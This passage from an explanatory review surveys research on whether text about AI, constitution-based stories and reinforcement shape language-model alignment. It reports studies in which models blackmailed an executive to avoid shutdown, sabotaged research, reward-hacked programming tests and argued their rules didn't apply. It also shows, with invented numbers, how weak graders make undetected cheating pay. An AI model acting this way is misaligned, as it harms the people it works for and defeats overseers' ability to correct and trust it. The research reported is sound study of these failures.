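In the calculation with the hundred purses, a sanction that came after the act had no direct effect on it. Moving the praise and reprimands to the beginning of the stories would test whether the order matters in practice.

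The most useful variation would change who delivers the sanction. In some stories it would be the advisers' firm, and in others a grader that scores AI systems giving financial advice. A late checkpoint from a run like o3's might respond strongly to the grader and hardly at all to the firm. That would mean it was using the text to find out how to earn a high score, and had learned little or nothing from what happened to the human advisers.

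## Do stories about AI systems change how models act?

The financial advisers in the proposed experiment are people, and a story about an AI might influence an AI assistant more. The assistant was probably trained on many such stories, including plenty about machines that turn on their makers. Some researchers worry that models learn from such text how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. To test this, they have trained models on additional text in which an AI behaves well or badly.

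Researchers call an AI misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Alignment pretraining means choosing pretraining text that makes misalignment less likely.

### Fifteen million documents about hard choices

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on data that differed mainly in its text about AI. They trained each model, which had 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer or better material in a final stage called midtraining.

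The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 test questions based on blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters about the dangers of AI. Each question puts an AI in a difficult situation and offers it two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give the successor the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The bad option is usually tempting because it would bring the AI more power, resources or freedom.

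Other models took 2,671 of the questions and wrote thousands of documents about each. About half the documents showed an AI taking the good option, and half showed an AI taking the bad one. They included research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. The researchers told the writing models to explain why the AI made its choice and rejected the alternative. One model trained on text that included the documents about good AIs, and another on text that included those about bad AIs. In each case the documents made up about 1% of the text. A third model trained on web text from which the researchers had removed nearly everything about AI, and a fourth trained on ordinary web text.

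The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and had it choose between the two actions. They averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, with the options in both orders. The table gives the percentage of bad choices. The last column is for models that had also gone through post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
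|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Nearly all text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about good AIs reduced bad choices from 45% to 9%. They worked equally well on questions that none of the documents covered, so the model had not just memorised answers. However, those questions had the same form as the covered ones and dealt with similar dangers.

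The 45% is less alarming than it looks, because a model would score 50% by choosing at random or by always choosing the first option. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias towards one position, so it may have been bad at the test. The documents about bad AIs raised the score only to 51% and had no effect on the other questions. They had a much larger effect when the researchers added them at the very end of training. A model trained on half a billion tokens of them at that stage chose the bad option 73.5% of the time, while one trained on the same amount about good AIs did so less than 1% of the time.

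The benefit of the good documents remained after post-training, which was the same for every model. Surprisingly, the model that had read about bad AIs throughout pretraining was also better than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for later training to correct. That would fit the finding in *Safety Pretraining* that deleting bad examples can make a model less safe. But when the documents about bad AIs came at the end of pretraining, the model was still worse than the ordinary one after post-training, at 43%.

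OLMo 2, an openly available model of about the same size, made bad choices only 8% of the time with the same instruction, so a good score on this test doesn't require special documents. The documents also didn't protect models against later bad training. When the researchers trained their models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly malicious, as earlier models had after training on insecure code.

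### Stories about an AI that follows its constitution

Most of those documents were articles, not stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested fiction on larger models and measured how those models behaved when acting on their own.

In a well-known test, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The Claude 4 models often threatened to expose the affair. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and rarely had the model act alone with software tools. They think Claude, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. As evidence, they cite a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet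 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers therefore gave the model different stories to draw on. They showed a base model Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document about how Claude should think and behave, and had the base model write fiction about a superintelligent AI that follows it. They then trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary conversations. This model misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one trained only on the conversations, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

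A much larger set, which combined stories with articles, blog posts and other documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That result alone can't show how much the stories contributed. In another experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to sets of documents they had already tested. Blackmail and other misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Some of this drop may have come from the extra text, because larger sets of documents worked better even when no stories were added.

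These 12,000 stories describe what the AI thinks and feels as it sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Many involve only a trying conversation with a user. The researchers wanted to show what they call good mental health, on the theory that a model's idea of a character comes largely from human psychology.

The researchers also checked whether such gains last. They took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution, and gave them all reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. Those three kept their advantage throughout. This is encouraging, but the rewards pushed the models in the same direction as the documents, and none of the four had been trained on stories alone.

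### Showing the act and giving the reasons

An experiment with conversations suggests why the inner monologue might matter. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 examples in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept only those in which the assistant resists. The examples closely resembled the blackmail test and two others, about sabotage and framing someone for a crime, but training on them reduced the average misconduct rate across the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

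The researchers then generated new answers with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the assistant's role and oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training the model on the answers. As before, the assistant did not misbehave in any example, but now it usually discussed its values instead of ignoring the opportunity. After this training, the model's rate of misconduct fell to about 3%.

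In both cases the model learned from an assistant that behaved well, so demonstrating the right action was evidently not enough. The answers that gave reasons may also have been better in other ways. In one, for example, the assistant plans to challenge an unfair decision through the proper channels, which gives a model an alternative to resisting.

In the most efficient training examples, a user described their own ethical dilemma and Claude gave careful advice. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI itself was tempted, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.

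An assistant's reasons for its behaviour can include the threat of punishment. In one sample answer, an assistant that could falsify performance data notes that a company email lists unauthorised changes as grounds for dismissal. It also says that it opposes deception and that changing the data would be falsification. A model trained on many such answers might learn to value honesty or to worry about dismissal, and these tests would not show which.

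### Angels and Huckleberry Finn

Other attempts to use fiction have been less successful. Tice and colleagues tried two sets of long stories during midtraining. One contained 5,219 classic works rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented symbol for a name. Both worked much less well than the short documents about hard choices.

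*Special Persona Training*, an undated progress report, describes the project that apparently produced the stories about the virtuous being. The project generated 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. Angelic beings appear in them as advisers, neighbours or village elders and are always helpful. The researchers hoped that telling the model it was one of these beings would avoid the association with AIs that go mad or betray humanity, which are common in fiction.

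The results were mildly positive. When Tice and colleagues' prompt told the model that it was one of the beings in the stories, it made fewer bad choices than a model trained on ordinary text. But *Special Persona Training* reports that the stories seemed to work less well than dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. It says fiction now seems less promising as an efficient way to give an AI a character, and suggests trying something as simple as *CocoMelon*, a cartoon for toddlers.

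Long stories are at a disadvantage because most of their words go to plot and scenery. In these sets, the good character was also often a minor one, but the short documents were about the same situations as the test. A small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story about a raft on the Mississippi to a question about deceiving auditors, just as many kindergarten children thought the *Clifford* episode was only about dogs.

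Anthropic's stories may have worked better because its models were larger, because an AI was the main character, or because the stories explained the AI's thinking. The two groups also used different tests. Nobody has yet trained one model on both kinds of story and compared the results.

### Retests with further training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a retest of Tice and colleagues' documents on a much more capable model, similar to o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about good AIs, another on 230,000 about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar problems, without any safety training.

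On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. This order did not hold on more realistic tests. The copy trained on text about good AIs did better on a blackmail scenario, but the copy trained on text about bad ones did better on a set of moral dilemmas, and the two scored about the same on most of the other conversational tests. When the three copies acted as agents, for example on programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, they did not differ significantly on average.

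Both sets of documents improved results on some conversational tests. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, however the AI in the text behaves. If so, part of the benefit researchers attribute to good role models may come from the topic. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

These results don't contradict the persistence that Anthropic found, because the later training was very different. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced what its documents taught, whereas OpenAI rewarded correct answers to technical problems, which had little to do with what the documents taught.

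*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed criticism. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter that favours qualified crews with the least recent work, and another describes clerks who always hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other. They then gave every copy the same 8,192 examples of assignments in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest.

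When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the copy that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So the documents determined which motive each model learned from identical examples. But replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk put price first reduced how often the model followed the charter from 90% to 13%. In conversation, the model still knew the charter and endorsed it as readily as before.

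With only the original examples, the model followed the charter no matter how much more the right crew charged. After the 164 conflicting examples, it followed the charter less often as the price difference grew.

In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Reading about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the other two rules from 19% to 53%, but raised a smaller model's rate only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed documents that showed a clerk applying these two rules to particular crews and replaced them with general descriptions of clerks who followed the rules.

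Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a third model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when later training used example assignments, but by only 8 points when later training used rewards and the model answered without first writing out its reasoning. A version that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still hired the cheapest crew.

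Baines and colleagues studied mainly one artificial task and usually trained each version only once. They expect that leading companies have better methods. They also review studies with more favourable results. Chloe Li and colleagues developed Model Spec Midtraining, in which a model reads documents about its model spec before it trains on example conversations. A model spec is the developer's written account of how the model should behave. They found that reading these documents first can shape what the model learns from the conversations. Desiree Cho and colleagues found that reading about a constitution helped in several settings, but helped less when the model was under active pressure to misbehave.

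Together, the experiments suggest that text about AIs is most useful when later training doesn't settle how a model should act, and that a small amount of contrary training can outweigh a large amount of such text.

### What makes a story work?

Kutasov and colleagues write that they "remain uncertain about what exactly is required". They suspect that showing a psychologically healthy character matters, but say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough. Features of the stories that might matter include what the character does, the reasons it gives, how much it resembles the Assistant and what happens to it afterwards.

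The character's conduct clearly matters. Tice and colleagues' documents about good and bad AIs covered the same situations in the same formats, and both kinds explained the AI's reasons, yet they had very different effects on the small models. The charter experiment also showed that models learn more from concrete cases than from general descriptions. This is compatible with the poor results of the angel stories, because a clerk's report about one assignment is short and concerns a single rule, while good deeds can be hard to pick out in a 10,000-word tale.

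The evidence for narrated reasons, the fall from 15% to 3%, comes from conversations in which the assistant speaks for itself rather than from fiction. A fair test with fiction would compare the same stories with and without the inner monologue.

The character's likeness to the Assistant probably matters too, since the name Claude affected behaviour so much in the sabotage test. This likeness is harder to achieve than one might expect. After reading about the constitution, models answered somewhat differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think?", and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The character may not need to be an AI, since *Story Imprinting* found no clear advantage for AI characters over human ones.

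There is little sign that stories must show consequences to change how models act. Tice and colleagues published sample documents that include a good and a bad version of one scenario, in which an AI checks another AI's code and finds a flaw that could let intruders into a data centre. In both versions, the AI expects that reporting the flaw will lead to an unwelcome audit of its own work. It reports the flaw and accepts the audit in the good version, and declares the code safe to avoid the audit in the bad one. Honesty leads to the same unwelcome result in both, so a model can't be learning from the good version that honesty is rewarded.

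Other samples mention sanctions mainly as something the AI foresees. In one, an AI decides not to build itself a secret way into a computer system, partly because this could bring penalties and tighter restrictions. In a science fiction passage, an AI that has escaped human control decides against conquest, and the text ends before anyone responds. These are a few abridged examples out of nearly 15 million, and others may well end with thanks or a shutdown. The instructions for the models that wrote them covered the AI's action, reasons and preferences, but not its reward. Anthropic's published prompt for its first set of stories likewise specifies an AI that embodies the constitution, but not how anyone treats it.

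Adding rewards to the stories might even do harm. If honest AIs in stories always prosper, a model could learn to be honest because honesty is rewarded, and then stop when it isn't. Hu and colleagues saw a hint of this in their largest model, which reasoned about reward more often after reading about an honest Claude. A story in which an AI reports the flaw, loses its position and still thinks it was right would give a model less reason to connect honesty with success.

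Researchers could test these possibilities with four versions of the story about the flawed code. The AI would report the flaw in all four, but only two would give its reasons. In each pair, the managers would thank the AI in one version and shut it down in the other. If models became more honest after reading the reasons, whatever the managers did, the stories would be working by example and explanation. If only the stories with grateful managers had an effect, that would be vicarious reinforcement.

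## What does direct reinforcement add to reading?

A story in which an AI finds a flaw in some code and reports it can show a model how an honest AI behaves, but it won't help much if the model has already declared the code safe and then notices the flaw. Reinforcement learning weights each of the model's own acts by its reward, which training on text prediction never does. It also gives the model feedback in the situations its acts lead to, even if no one has written about them.

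### One mistake leads to another

Robotics researchers encountered this problem in imitation learning long before chatbots existed. A program might learn to drive by predicting what an expert driver does at each moment. The expert rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. When the program drifts a little, it reaches a situation that the recordings barely cover, makes a larger error, and drifts further.

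Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of mistakes can then be as high as

T² × ε

If mistakes had no effect on what came next, the expected number of mistakes would be only T × ε. Suppose a learner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making its first mistake at each step, and gets every step after that wrong. Over 100 steps it makes about five mistakes on average, instead of 0.1. Over 200 steps it makes about 19, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the mistakes. This is close to the worst case, and a learner that can recover from mistakes does much better.

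A model that learned honesty from accounts of honest bookkeepers could have the same difficulty, because honest bookkeepers seldom have a false entry of their own to explain. Characters who make false entries are mostly embezzlers, who cover them up. Once the model has made one false entry, the most likely continuation may therefore be another.

Language models do drift in this way. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that as a task goes on, agents trained by imitation get further from the situations the expert encountered. A model's own errors also seem to make further errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model did better on a long, simple task when the researchers removed older turns from its context, so that it saw fewer of its past mistakes. But in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*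 (2026), where models looked up numbers and added them, this effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning can therefore prevent some compounding errors without reward, at least on tasks this simple.

### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in each situation the learner reaches. They add the answers to the training data, retrain the learner, and repeat. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, provided the expert could recover from a mistake fairly easily. If one mistake ruins everything that follows, as when a car goes over a cliff, the guarantee may be no better than before.

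The expert in this method corrects the learner rather than rewarding or punishing anyone, and a correction gives more information than a score. A parent who says "give it back and say sorry" tells a child what to do next, whereas a child who is scolded may learn only that he has done something wrong.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to agents that fix software bugs. A stronger model (the teacher) and a weaker one (the student) took turns at random on each problem, with the teacher taking a smaller share of the turns as training went on. At every step, the teacher wrote down what it would do, and the student learned to predict the teacher's choice. Students with four and eight billion weights then solved 27.3% and 29.8% of a standard set of real problems, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative method.

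The alternatives included reinforcement learning and plain imitation of the same teacher. The advantage over plain imitation probably comes from correcting the student in situations it had helped to create. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair, because that method used only 293 of the more than 2,000 training tasks. Still, the result suggests that part of the benefit of direct reinforcement is feedback on situations the learner helped to create, which it can also get without a reward.

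### Taking one's own act as evidence

A model that learns by prediction can also draw the wrong conclusion from what it has just done. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, so in records of the expert's choices, the opened box always contains the prize.

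Now a model trained on these records has to choose, without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, treats the choice as though the expert had made it, and becomes certain of winning. The two probabilities it should keep apart are

P(prize | the expert opens box 1) = 1

P(prize | the model opens box 1) = ½

Ortega and colleagues solve the problem by treating the model's own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about the world until their effects appear. The problem does not arise if the model's input includes everything the expert knew. In practice, input that describes the situation in enough detail often comes close to including everything relevant.

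Much of what people know about norms is hidden in the same way. In a story, a guest who calls his host by her first name usually knows that she likes it. A model playing a new guest might guess that it can use her first name, then take its own use of the name as a sign that they are old friends, and tease her about her cooking. Her frown would correct this mistake, but the model could learn from the frown during the conversation, without any change to its weights, so the sanction would work as information rather than reinforcement.

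*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a second problem, which arises when the records mix a few excellent performers with many poor ones. Suppose most people who start to confront a corrupt manager lose their nerve halfway and suffer for it. A model trained on these records will correctly predict that someone who takes the first step will probably suffer. If asked to imitate people who do well, it may avoid that step, even though a person who carried on to the end would succeed.

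### Seeing every reward and still failing

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tested whether a program could learn to play Atari video games by seeing every reward that another program received. In each pair of programs, one played, and both trained on the same records of its moves and points, in the same order. The passive program generally failed to learn to play well. Across 57 games, the two programs ranked different moves as best in more than 75% of situations on average.

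In another version, the passive program began as an exact copy of a trained player and then learned from records of that player's games. The program's play soon got worse in all but the easiest games.

According to the researchers, the passive program can overrate a move it has hardly ever seen, because these programs estimate a value for every possible move and a good player rarely makes the bad ones. A program that plays for itself tries the move, loses points, and lowers its estimate. In support of this, the passive program did better when the active one made more random moves.

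Reporting bias leaves similar gaps in text. But the comparison with language models is loose, because a base model imitates what people write and doesn't need to estimate how well each possible act would turn out. Programs that imitate recorded play, such as the Decision Transformer, can do well without playing during training.

### Agents that punish each other

Researchers can use simulated societies to separate what a learner gains by watching punishments from what it gains by receiving them. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built a society in which agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. Agents can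 "zap" each other, and an agent zapped twice in a short time loses ten points.

Every agent also sees a public record of who zapped whom, and who could have done so but didn't. Part of its network learns from this record to predict what the group will punish. The researchers gave agents a small extra reward for zapping when the group would, and a penalty for zapping when it wouldn't. Agents got no extra reward for obeying, but they learned to obey because they lost points when they were zapped.

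Watching thus taught agents what the group disapproved of, and being punished taught them to avoid it. Watching also helped offenders learn what they had done wrong, because agents who had learned from the same record punished the same things. Groups that could learn by watching settled on one colour more often and earned more, even after subtracting the cost of the punishments. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from the punishments they had observed themselves did better than agents that could not learn by watching, but worse than those with the full record.

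The researchers had to stop training the predicting part of the network after a while, because otherwise the group's earnings rose and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents give up an offence, nobody gets zapped for it, and the network loses what it learned about that offence. A corpus has the advantage of preserving accounts of things that people no longer do.

Agents can learn the content of norms without seeing any punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents quickly worked out a group's rules by watching experienced members follow them. The study did not establish what would motivate an agent to comply.

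Direct punishment is especially useful when an act's natural consequences come too late. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, had agents gather 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. After 100 time steps, the poison cut the value of every later berry from four points to one. On their own, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because they ate so many other berries in the meantime.

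The researchers then made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and anyone who zapped the offender gained 15 points while the offender lost 35. Agents first got better at punishing offenders, then ate the berry less often. When the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo, agents suffered less from the poison. This pointless rule led to more offences early in training, which gave agents more practice at punishing and being punished.

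The extra rule increased the group's total reward only in the middle of training, partly because punishments reduce reward. The researchers also supplied the taboos and rewarded the agents who enforced them, so the experiment doesn't show how a group would come to have such rules. Text can also connect a habit to a delayed harm, since one sentence can describe both the habit and the illness it causes 30 years later.

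### Reading about cheating and being rewarded for it

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks. This alone did not make the model more misaligned. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks where such cheating earned a reward. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging research or cooperating with malicious people. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes this experiment and their attempt to repeat it.

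The model learned about cheating from the documents, and the rewards changed its tendencies, including some that nobody had rewarded. This fits the persona selection model, since the Assistant's own cheating is much stronger evidence about its character than a document about cheating is.

Text alone can sometimes make a model more misaligned. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained four openly available models on about 70,000 documents. In two of the four, the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. One reason may be that the documents were undiluted. Jose and Stastny report that when MacDiarmid's team used documents linking cheating with misalignment, they had to mix them with 99% other text to avoid an effect. Jose and Stastny's own documents, which presented cheating as acceptable, made their model more willing to misbehave in a blackmail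 scenario before it had received any reward. The documents also helped it learn to cheat faster once rewards began.

The effect of rewards also varied by model. In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, only two of the four models learned to cheat from the documents and rewards, and only one of those became clearly more misaligned than a version trained on tasks where cheating didn't work.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents. They rewarded Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on many kinds of programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Both models learned to cheat and did so often, but neither became noticeably more malicious in other ways.

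Perhaps a model becomes malicious only through both reading and reinforcement. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents may teach a model to see different forms of cheating as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character, so that rewarding the cheating also strengthens the malice. However, when they told a model during training that cheating was a clear sign of a broken, misaligned AI, and then rewarded it for cheating anyway, it still did not become malicious. Differences in the models, the tasks or the amount of training could also explain why their results differ from Anthropic's.

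### A trained character against a reward

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, reversed the order of events. They first trained a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to take on a character with rules such as being honest, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. The training used documents about the rules, then example answers, then reinforcement learning in which another model scored whether answers followed the rules. Afterwards, they rewarded gpt-oss-20b for breaking the rules.

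In one experiment, researchers rewarded versions of gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, and the versions with a trained character did so for 60%. After 120 steps there was little difference. The delay was about as long in a version trained without the rule against harm, so that rule did not account for it.

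The character did affect how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, the argument was that the object in question was "just a small weapon". An employee who earns a bonus for breaking the expenses rules may similarly decide that the rules don't cover taxis.

In the second experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and the models with a trained character learned to cheat despite their rule against it. But on short written tasks unlike those in training, they cheated only about half as often as the original model. Their honesty also held up better after the training on harmful requests. The character lasted best where the rewards had not directly opposed it, as the experiments on AI stories would suggest.

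Khursheed and colleagues also compared rules without reasons, rules the model should follow because they are in its constitution, and rules justified by a value. The reasons made little difference, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that explanations help. But the value was loyalty to America, which is an odd reason to refuse to help someone make a weapon. The researchers also used only one small model and trained each version of the character once. Because the character came partly from examples and rewards, the experiment can't show how well a character learned from documents alone would have lasted.

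### Learning to please the grader

These experiments show that direct reward can overpower what a model has read. This helps if the grader rewards good conduct, but a grader can only reward what it sees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 40% of its programming tasks honestly and gets one point for each success. If it cheats, it gets one point when the grader misses the cheating and loses one when the grader notices. A grader that notices 20% of the time gives cheating an average reward of

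0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

Honest work earns an average reward of only 0.4, while an undetected cheat earns a full point, so grading more attempts will teach the model to cheat more reliably. Each undetected cheat reinforces cheating, much as driving home drunk without being stopped reinforces drunk driving. If the grader detects 40% of cheats, the average reward for cheating falls to 0.2, which is less than honest work earns. But if it catches every clumsy cheat and misses every subtle one, the model can still earn the full point by cheating subtly.

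Even accurate rewards may teach a model to look for what its grader scores highly, as the growing grader gap in OpenAI's o3 suggests. Yudelson and Ivanov's models also sought rewards more after training, mainly on programming tasks and where the way to score was obvious. They often failed to look for rewards that were harder to find, so the researchers think the models had learned a collection of tricks and only a weak general desire for reward. Such a model might behave well only when it can see how someone will score it.

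Adding rewards for good conduct doesn't necessarily solve this. Khursheed and colleagues mixed questions about the rules into the programming tasks and rewarded answers that followed them, including answers about not gaming a measure of success. The models kept cheating at programming just as much. Training rewarded honesty in conversation but rewarded cheating in the programming tasks.
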